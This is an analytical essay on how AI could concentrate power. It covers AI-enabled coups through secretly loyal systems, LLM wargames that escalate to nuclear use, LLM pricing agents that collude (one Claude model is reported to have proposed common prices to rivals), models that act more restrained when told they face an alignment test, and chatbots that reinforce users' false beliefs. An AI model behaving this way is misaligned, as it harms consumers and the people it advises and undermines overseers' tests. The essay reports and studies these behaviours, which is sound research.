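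### Why coups depend on coordination

Soldiers also limit power by refusing to help overthrow a government, but a coup can succeed with very few of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The plotters won because the rest of the army did not intervene.

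Singh's *Seizing Power* explains why armies so often stand aside during coups. He studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

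Suppose two commanders must each decide whether to join a coup. Both prefer the government, so each gets 2 if both stay loyal, 0 if both join the coup and −10 if they take opposite sides. If a commander thinks the other will join with probability p, joining is worth 10p − 10 and staying loyal is worth 2 − 12p. Joining is better whenever p is above 12/22, or about 55%. A commander who prefers the government will therefore join the coup if he thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to join.

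Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing that the army is with them. Singh calls this "making a fact". Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, according to the review in Australian Outlook, perhaps because other officers are more likely to believe them. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, to which Singh devotes a chapter, had the support of the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But the plotters looked nervous on television, Boris Yeltsin defied them in public, and key units would not storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

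### How AI could remove the need for support

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could make coups possible even in established democracies. Soldiers there expect each other to defend the constitution, but an army of machines loyal to one person would obey that person regardless of which side seemed likely to win. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber operations, and they identify three risk factors.

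One factor is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey a particular leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, without anyone settling what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Another is secret loyalty, where a system seems to serve an institution but works for someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. A third is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. These factors reinforce each other. For example, a company head with exclusive access to the best AI would find it easier to hide a secret loyalty from inspectors.

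Davidson and colleagues propose the following rules for legitimate use.

| Proposed rule | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| AI systems obey the law and refuse to help others break it | Coups of every kind |
| No individual can command enough military AI to stage a coup | Robots loyal to one leader |
| AI systems refuse to help bypass a developer's security or insert secret loyalties | Secret loyalties |
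| The armed forces use AI from several independent developers | Secret loyalties |
| Powerful cyber capabilities go first towards protecting critical systems | Hacking of military AI |
| Several public bodies oversee AI weapons development | A secretly built private force |
| Many people have access to AI for general work and strategy | Exclusive access |
| Government AI does not serve a party or entrench those in office | Gradual erosion of democracy |

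They admit that the first rule is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims to be acting lawfully. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes research on how to design AI that complies with laws made by legitimate institutions, but that doesn't settle which institution an AI system should believe. A leader trying to seize power could also abolish the rules. Davidson and colleagues answer that many leaders might attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would help. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says there is a chance to pass such rules in the United States, because a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has drawn Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. Congress could also add the rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every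 year.

Using several AI developers to supply an army resembles counterbalancing, an old precaution in which a ruler divides the armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) warns that the AI equivalent works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. If three developers supplied the army but all their systems ran in one company's data centres, that company could disable them all.

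Robot soldiers could also make coups harder. Thousands of robots running the same model would probably respond to the same order in the same way, so a few decisions made during training would replace the separate decisions of many soldiers. If developers had trained the model well to refuse a coup, a plotter couldn't win over one battalion and bluff the others. But if the model would assist a coup, there would be no reluctant units to stop it.

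AI could also make it easier to stay in power afterwards. A human guard's loyalty can waver, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

This bears most directly on the race between blocs, which could push governments to automate their armies before the safeguards are ready. Davidson and colleagues add that whoever seized power in the leading country might then be able to dominate the rest of the world. The history of coups is good evidence that reluctant soldiers restrain leaders, but it includes no coup that machines carried out.

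### Companies that ruled and companies that states broke up

A company could also acquire its own soldiers. Queen Elizabeth I of England chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after its army defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, the company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. In Weber's terms, it had moved from market power to authority. It ran courts and, by the early nineteenth century, commanded about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

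The East India Company is the best historical support for the claim that private owners can become rulers, which is the part of techno-feudalism with the least evidence today. But the company expanded where the Mughal empire was losing control, and it had a charter and naval support from a strong state at home. An AI company might find similar conditions in a country that relies on foreign technology for its public services. Repeating this in Washington or Beijing would be much harder.

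The British Parliament took control of the East India Company gradually. It began to regulate the company in 1773, created a government board to supervise it in 1784 and had ended its trading monopolies by 1833. The company still governed India until 1858, when the Crown took over because the company's own Indian soldiers had rebelled the year before. An AI company with an automated army might not face such a rebellion. Indians gained little power when the company lost it, so a state that defeats a company does not necessarily return power to the people the company ruled.

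Standard Oil faced a state much stronger than itself. John D. Rockefeller's company refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, the federal government sued the company in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up into 34 companies in 1911. By then, competitors and new oil fields had reduced its share to about two-thirds. This case counts against the idea that economic dominance leads to political rule. It is weaker evidence that a break-up makes owners less powerful, because Rockefeller became richer as shares in the new companies rose.

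Seven companies, three of them descended from Standard Oil, controlled most oil outside the West for decades, until the nationalisations of the 1970s. The oil states' governments could seize the wells because the wells were on their territory. A country that rents AI from abroad could seize a local data centre, but the AI's owner might be able to delete the model or withhold updates.

Even the American government might find it harder to break up an AI company than an oil refiner. The case against Standard Oil lasted almost five years, and a leading AI developer could change radically in that time. If the army and the tax office used the company's models, officials would also have to keep their services running during a break-up, and a race with China would give them a reason not to weaken a leading American company. These obstacles don't make a break-up impossible, but they suggest that governments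 would need to preserve alternative suppliers before coming to depend on one company.

### When one country industrialised first

The industrial revolution is the closest precedent for one country outgrowing others. Britain industrialised first, and by 1880 it made more than a fifth of the world's manufactured goods. Davidson and colleagues use Britain as an example of economic dominance leading to military advantage. In the First Opium War of 1839–1842, British steamships helped defeat China, which had many times Britain's population.

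Britain tried to keep its technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines there largely from memory. By 1913, the United States and Germany each manufactured more than Britain. This precedent supports one part of the theory of rival blocs, that a technological lead can let a country dominate those that lack the technology. It gives less support to the idea that the leader stays ahead permanently, because other countries copied Britain.

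AI could shorten or lengthen a technological lead. A thief can copy a model much faster than Slater could build a mill, but the leader could also improve much faster than Britain did. China had nothing like a nuclear deterrent in 1840, so a lead today might give a country less power over a nuclear-armed rival than Britain had over China.

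## Experiments on decisions handed to AI

People made the decisions in the historical cases, whether they were ministers sending British steamships to China or officers in the coups that Singh studied. To learn what might change when AI makes or prepares such decisions, researchers have put AI systems in charge of simulated countries and companies. They have also tested how people respond to AI advice and how AI chooses between human work and AI work.

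### Wargames between language models

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight fictional nations interacting over 14 days. In each run, the same language model controlled all eight. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack.

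The researchers scored each action by severity, with −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

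Rivera and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had given the nations conflicting goals, and all five models are now obsolete.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. This is a bad sign for any standoff that relies on threats if AI advises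 both sides.

But the rules encouraged this behaviour. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory ended the game. To simulate accidents, the program also turned between 5% and 15% of nuclear moves into more extreme ones. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to start all-out war, although Payne himself reports the accidents.

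A much larger study had milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and no model chose to use them in more than 2%.

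The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues report the share of answers that included nuclear use, while Payne reports the share of games. His games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. The highest rate for any model in the larger study was 1.9%. If every decision independently carried that chance of nuclear use, 45% of games that long would include it. Payne's rules, his choice of models and the way each move provokes the next could account for the rest of the gap. A low rate per decision is not very reassuring if a government consults a model many times in one crisis.

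### How wording and rules change the outcome

Several experiments changed one feature of a simulation and kept the rest the same. Jensen and colleagues put different real countries in the same situation. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win without risk of retaliation. Touchent varied the language of the prompt and the language the model had to reason in.

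In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a wargame in which AI players could write their own moves and, at first, choose their own goals.

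| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | The scenario had a deadline | GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, up from 17% |
| Jensen and colleagues | The model advised North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threats or use rose from 10% to 31% of answers |
| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason in Japanese instead of English | Launches fell from 93% to 37% |
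| Chupilkin | The prompt mentioned an alignment test | Average willingness to start a war fell from 21 to 7 |
| League and Dawson | One side received an explicit goal of winning the dispute | Nuclear attacks began, after earlier games without any |

Some of these effects are better established than others. Chupilkin collected 12,800 answers, and all 20 models moved in the same direction. League and Dawson played only a few games of each kind, and they can't tell whether the difference from Payne's results came from the goals or from the free choice of moves. The language effect appeared in only some models, and five of the nine Touchent tested launched in nearly every case, whatever the language.

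Even identical prompts produced different advice. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model received each prompt five times and gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks such a model only once could mistake a chance result for a considered judgement.

Chupilkin's models became less warlike under the alignment sentence, which is a problem for the whole field because most safety tests look like tests. A government that tested a model openly might see more restraint than it would get in a crisis. The shift came mainly from the models giving less weight to the chance of winning and to public support. The evidence that they gave relatively more weight to civilian deaths was weak.

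It isn't clear that AI is generally more aggressive than people, either. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human players in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's in the first rounds and then diverged, but their stated reasons were mostly about stability and cooperation. For the race between blocs, the experiments support only the narrow conclusion that AI advisers can make a crisis worse under some goals and deadlines. Those who write the goals therefore influence the outcome, even if they never see the individual decisions.

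### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Simulated markets raise the question of whether AI systems can harm people without anyone having told them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each seller's algorithm keeps a table that estimates how much profit each price will bring in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After seeing its profit, it updates the estimate:

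new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α controls how quickly the algorithm learns, and δ how much weight it gives to future profits. The last term lets it learn that a price cut now leads to lower profits later, because the rival responds. Over many rounds, the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than they would under competition, though they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

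The study's demand formula shows why punishment works. Suppose each product costs 1 to make and the market has 100 potential customers.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

A gains about 7 in one round by undercutting. If both sellers then spend even one round at competitive prices, A loses about 11, so the price cut leaves it worse off.

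Sceptics doubted this would matter in practice, because Q-learning needs a long and costly training period and competitors can exploit it. Language models don't need such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and write notes for their next turn, but could not contact each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

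Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a seller with a lower price typically sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without intending to fix prices.

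To find out why, the researchers restarted the simulation more than 3,000 times and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then charged substantially more, which is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, so they weren't limited to an old model.

Later studies show that the effect depends on the market and on how companies set up their agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a small open-weight reasoning model with different numbers of sellers. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle on high prices, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers did not settle on high prices within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. This suggests that ordinary competition policy, which tries to keep enough sellers in a market, would also help against AI collusion.

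Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. They paired seven conventional learning algorithms in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Q-learning was not among the seven, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier study, but it shows that most such algorithms need not collude. Language models that set a price every round and saw their rival's past prices could keep prices high. When two models received only summaries and revised their strategy every 25 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level. A regulator therefore can't tell whether an agent will collude just by reading its instructions.

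AI agents can also divide up a market or make explicit deals. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that sold several products and came to specialise, which reduced competition between them. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents while running a simulated vending business. The model later wrote that its "pricing coordination worked".

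These results support one part of the theory of gradual disempowerment, that many separate acts of delegation can have an effect nobody ordered. But the sellers in these simulations profit at their customers' expense and can still change the agents' instructions or switch them off. The simulations don't establish whether pricing software has the same effect in real markets.

### When people defer to a machine

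Many governments and companies promise that a person will make the final decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made this promise about nuclear weapons. Such a promise has little effect if the person accepts whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

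*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries that tested whether people trust AI too much or too little. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI had a slight tendency to distrust it. Automation bias, or trusting the system too much, appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results.

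Most soldiers and officials are better trained for their decisions than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with participants from the US Military Academy, who judged AI's abilities more accurately and were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but the paper points out that senior commanders could still build a flawed system into the whole organisation, and a careful operator could do little about it.

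Research on public officials has also not found that they defer blindly to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more careful.

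Deferring less doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose an AI system classifies 100 aircraft and gets 90 right. A reviewer who corrects half of its ten errors but also overrules a tenth of its correct answers fixes five mistakes and makes nine new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. An organisation that looks only at accuracy would have a reason to remove the reviewer, and that reason would get stronger as the AI improved. People could therefore lose control of decisions even if they showed no automation bias.

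All the experiments are also limited by their short length. A participant who judges a few cases has no time to lose a skill, get used to a reliable system or worry about a manager who wants more cases per hour. In the benefits office example, officials had only six seconds per decision, so their review was useless however sceptical they were.

### Whether AI prefers work by AI

If AI systems choose whom to hire, fund or buy from, a small bias in their choices could matter more than any single decision. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models favour text written by other language models. The team included Jan Kulveit, who also led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*. A model had to choose between two items, such as products or scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

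The models mostly chose the item with the AI-written description. This could mean that AI writes better descriptions, so the researchers also asked people to choose. People's preference for the AI-written versions was generally weaker. Laurito and colleagues conclude that AI systems might come to discriminate against humans in general without anyone intending it.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable sign that models favoured their own writing over that of other models. They seem to favour AI-written text whichever model produced it. That makes the bias less useful to any one AI company, since a seller could use OpenAI's model to write text that Google's model would favour. The bias fits gradual disempowerment better than techno-feudalism, because the people who lose are those who write without AI.

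Repeated selection could make the disadvantage much larger. Suppose half the proposals in a competition are by people and half by AI, all are equally good, and an AI judge compares them in random pairs. If the AI-written proposal wins 70% of the mixed pairs, people's share of the surviving proposals falls from 50% to 40% after one round, 30% after two and 22% after three.

Applicants could avoid much of this bias by letting an AI rewrite their proposals. They would have to pay for an AI tool, but the ideas and the income could still be theirs. The experiments tested descriptions written by models that are now old, and gave the judge little else to go on. An employer that knew how well its staff had worked for the past five years might be less swayed by style. So the studies provide some evidence that AI judges prefer AI-written descriptions, but they don't show that AI systems would pass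 over better human work or give contracts and property to each other.

### Who controls the experiment

In all these studies, the experimenters had most of the power. They wrote the goals, decided which actions were possible and could restart the simulation. Power, meaning the ability to secure an outcome against resistance, depends on that kind of control. An AI that wins one of Payne's games gains points on a territory scale, but no general can refuse its orders, no ally can desert it and no citizen can vote it out. The games can show how two AI advisers might drive each other to escalate, but not whether either bloc would obey its adviser or could dominate the other afterwards.

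The pricing experiments simulate customers with a formula that reacts to prices, so these customers can't complain to a competition authority, start a rival business or elect a government that bans the software. Participants in the studies of automation bias can ignore the AI without harming themselves, but a ministry that has dismissed its caseworkers might be unable to ignore it. None of these experiments lets that kind of dependence build up.

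A better laboratory test would run for months. Participants would depend on an AI system for real income and could dismiss it, but doing so would become harder as they lost practice. Researchers could then observe when people stopped overruling the AI, and whether they still could. Even this test would measure only the dependence of a few volunteers. The power of a company or a government also depends on courts, armies and other institutions that no laboratory can reproduce.

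## Observed delegation in markets, companies and public offices

Outside the laboratory, people can complain about a decision, challenge it in court or vote out the politicians behind it. As a result, companies and governments have sometimes had to take decisions back from software. The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that such reversals will get harder as staff lose their skills and organisations lose their alternatives to the software. Real cases are most informative when they show who reversed the delegation, how long it took and why.

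### Pricing software at petrol stations

Pricing algorithms in laboratory markets have learned to keep prices high without communicating. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the same happens among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

German stations have to report their price changes to a public database, but the database doesn't show which stations use the software. Assad and colleagues therefore searched each station's price history for structural breaks, abrupt and lasting changes in behaviour. A station has probably delegated pricing to an algorithm if it starts to change its prices more often, in smaller steps and with a faster response to its rivals. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software went on general sale.

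Stations that adopt software may also differ from those that don't. An owner might buy it because new houses nearby are bringing in customers, in which case profits would have risen without it. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters. A brand's choice to adopt the software across its network has little to do with demand near any one station, so if margins rise at its stations afterwards, the software is a more likely cause.

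In 2020, Assad and colleagues issued an earlier version of the study with these estimates. The margin is the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

| Local market | Who adopts the software | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station | The only station | No increase |
| Two or more stations | The average adopter | 9% rise |
| Exactly two stations | One of the two | None |
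| Exactly two stations | Both | 28% rise |

The software probably raised margins by weakening competition. If it had only predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors, and they didn't. In the two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay is consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other, although price data alone can't show what the algorithms learned.

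The effect on any one driver is small. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin would add €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank, and the price board would not show the reason.

Any owner could easily switch the software off, but none has a reason to. Margins in a two-station market were no higher when only one station used the software than when neither did, so the first owner to stop would probably lose the extra profit. Nobody has shown that the owners agreed to fix prices, so competition authorities have no conventional cartel to prosecute.

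### Landlords and RealPage

In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. It alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, which helped them raise rents together instead of competing for tenants. The alleged data sharing made RealPage a clearer target for prosecutors than the petrol stations, whose algorithms had no such pool of private data, as far as anyone knows.

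The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had drawn attention to the software, reported that RealPage would stop using landlords' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents and stop running the market surveys that collected such data. But the company could still train its models on nonpublic data that was at least a year old.

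Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) describes a three-year monitorship. The settlement itself lasts seven years, or four if the Justice Department decides that supervision is no longer needed, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The U.S. Department of Justice says RealPage must also cooperate in the case against property managers that used the software. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), three and a half years after ProPublica's investigation. Landlords had meanwhile agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' own claims.

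The prosecutors stopped the sharing of current data, but they did not make landlords set rents themselves. RealPage can still sell its software, and the law firm Taft advises the property industry in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can carry on "mostly with business as usual". Ending the sharing may be enough to restore competition if the shared data caused the problem, but not if the algorithms can also learn from public prices to keep rents high, as the petrol study suggests they might.

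The case does show that delegation by private companies is still open to political control. New York State passed its own ban on rent-setting software that coordinates between landlords in October 2025. The landlords could still manage without the software, and tenants are numerous enough for politicians to care about them.

### AI companies that delegate their own research

Landlords took years to rely on pricing software, but AI companies have handed part of their own work to AI within months. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

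The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from start to finish after a high-level instruction. A person still supervises. In about 90% of the work, Claude does large chunks under close human direction, which Anthropic calls collaboration. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the 90% presumably includes the work that Claude leads.

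Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings. This makes the measurement easy to repeat, but models may rate models' work too highly, as the experiments on AI-written text suggest. If the rating method stayed the same, the rise from February to August is more reliable than the level in either month, because a constant bias would affect both.

METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, progress without that assistance would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

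METR's estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, even though it is the most open of its kind so far.

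People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of labour across about 400,000 coding sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

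This division can leave people in control, as it does when an architect relies on builders, but it works less well if nobody can check their work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, too many for people to follow step by step, so supervision increasingly depends on automated monitoring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

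Anthropic has not reversed the delegation, but says it would expect its figures to change if AI developers coordinated to slow down, as its chief executive has urged. That fits the theory's claim that competition puts an organisation that stops alone at a disadvantage. The figures also matter for the race between blocs, because when progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. This is far short of an intelligence explosion, although METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

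### People who ask a chatbot what to do

Most individuals delegate to AI one conversation at a time. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. People can delegate an important task without losing control of it. In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues try to identify the conversations in which people did lose control.

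Their 1.5 million conversations took place on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They illustrate the harms they looked for with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could override her values by pressuring her to put economic needs ahead of nature, or write a public comment for her that misrepresents her position.

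Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause such harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential is mild if a chatbot leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected, for example, and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. One Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

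The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her values | 0.018% | 270 |
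| Signs that a user had made inauthentic value judgements | None found | 0 |

The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. This level of potential harm was also more common among people who treated the chatbot as an authority or said they couldn't manage without it. The chatbot rarely made things up outright. More often, it confirmed what users already suspected when they asked it to.

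People can reverse a delegation only if they recognise that it went wrong. Some users noticed, such as those who regretted sending messages in Claude's words. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, even after they had ended a relationship or lost money.

The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The sample also covers only one week of one company's product, so it can't be used to track dependence that might grow over months. Still, the sample is good evidence that serious individual harm is uncommon per conversation but adds up across a large service. At the rate in the table's first row, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

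### Robodebt

Two governments lost control of automated decisions before language models were in general use, and both were using simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on arithmetic, and the Dutch tax authority used an early form of machine learning to assign risk scores.

Robodebt began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The welfare agency had long compared people's reported earnings with tax records, and its staff investigated the discrepancies and pursued about 20,000 cases a year. The new system removed most of the human checking and eventually started about 20,000 cases a week. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and used the average as their income for each fortnight. If the person had reported less, the system treated them as overpaid unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from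 years before.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose also that the full benefit was $550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. She was entitled to the full $550 she received each fortnight while unemployed, so she owed nothing. The averaging method would attribute $1,000 of income to each of those fortnights, which would cut her entitlement to $100 and create a false debt of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total.

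The method fails for anyone with irregular work, which includes many people on benefits. A caseworker who made this mistake would have harmed only the people whose files they handled, but the automated system repeated it across the country. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the government didn't appeal, so the rulings never reached the higher courts and helped only the people who had challenged their debts. When a woman sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency reduced her debt to zero before the court could decide whether the method was lawful. A second case succeeded that November, when the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. The government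 stopped relying on averaging alone and later promised refunds.

A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it named people it recommended for possible civil or criminal action. In 2024, the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The government agreed in 2025 to pay victims another A$475 million.

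The government had counted the expected savings in its budget, ministers had defended the scheme in public, and officials did not pass on unwelcome legal advice. These things, rather than anything about the software, made the scheme hard to switch off. This supports part of the theory, because an institution kept harming people while its formal safeguards remained in place. But the motives were not new, and the courts could still end the scheme.

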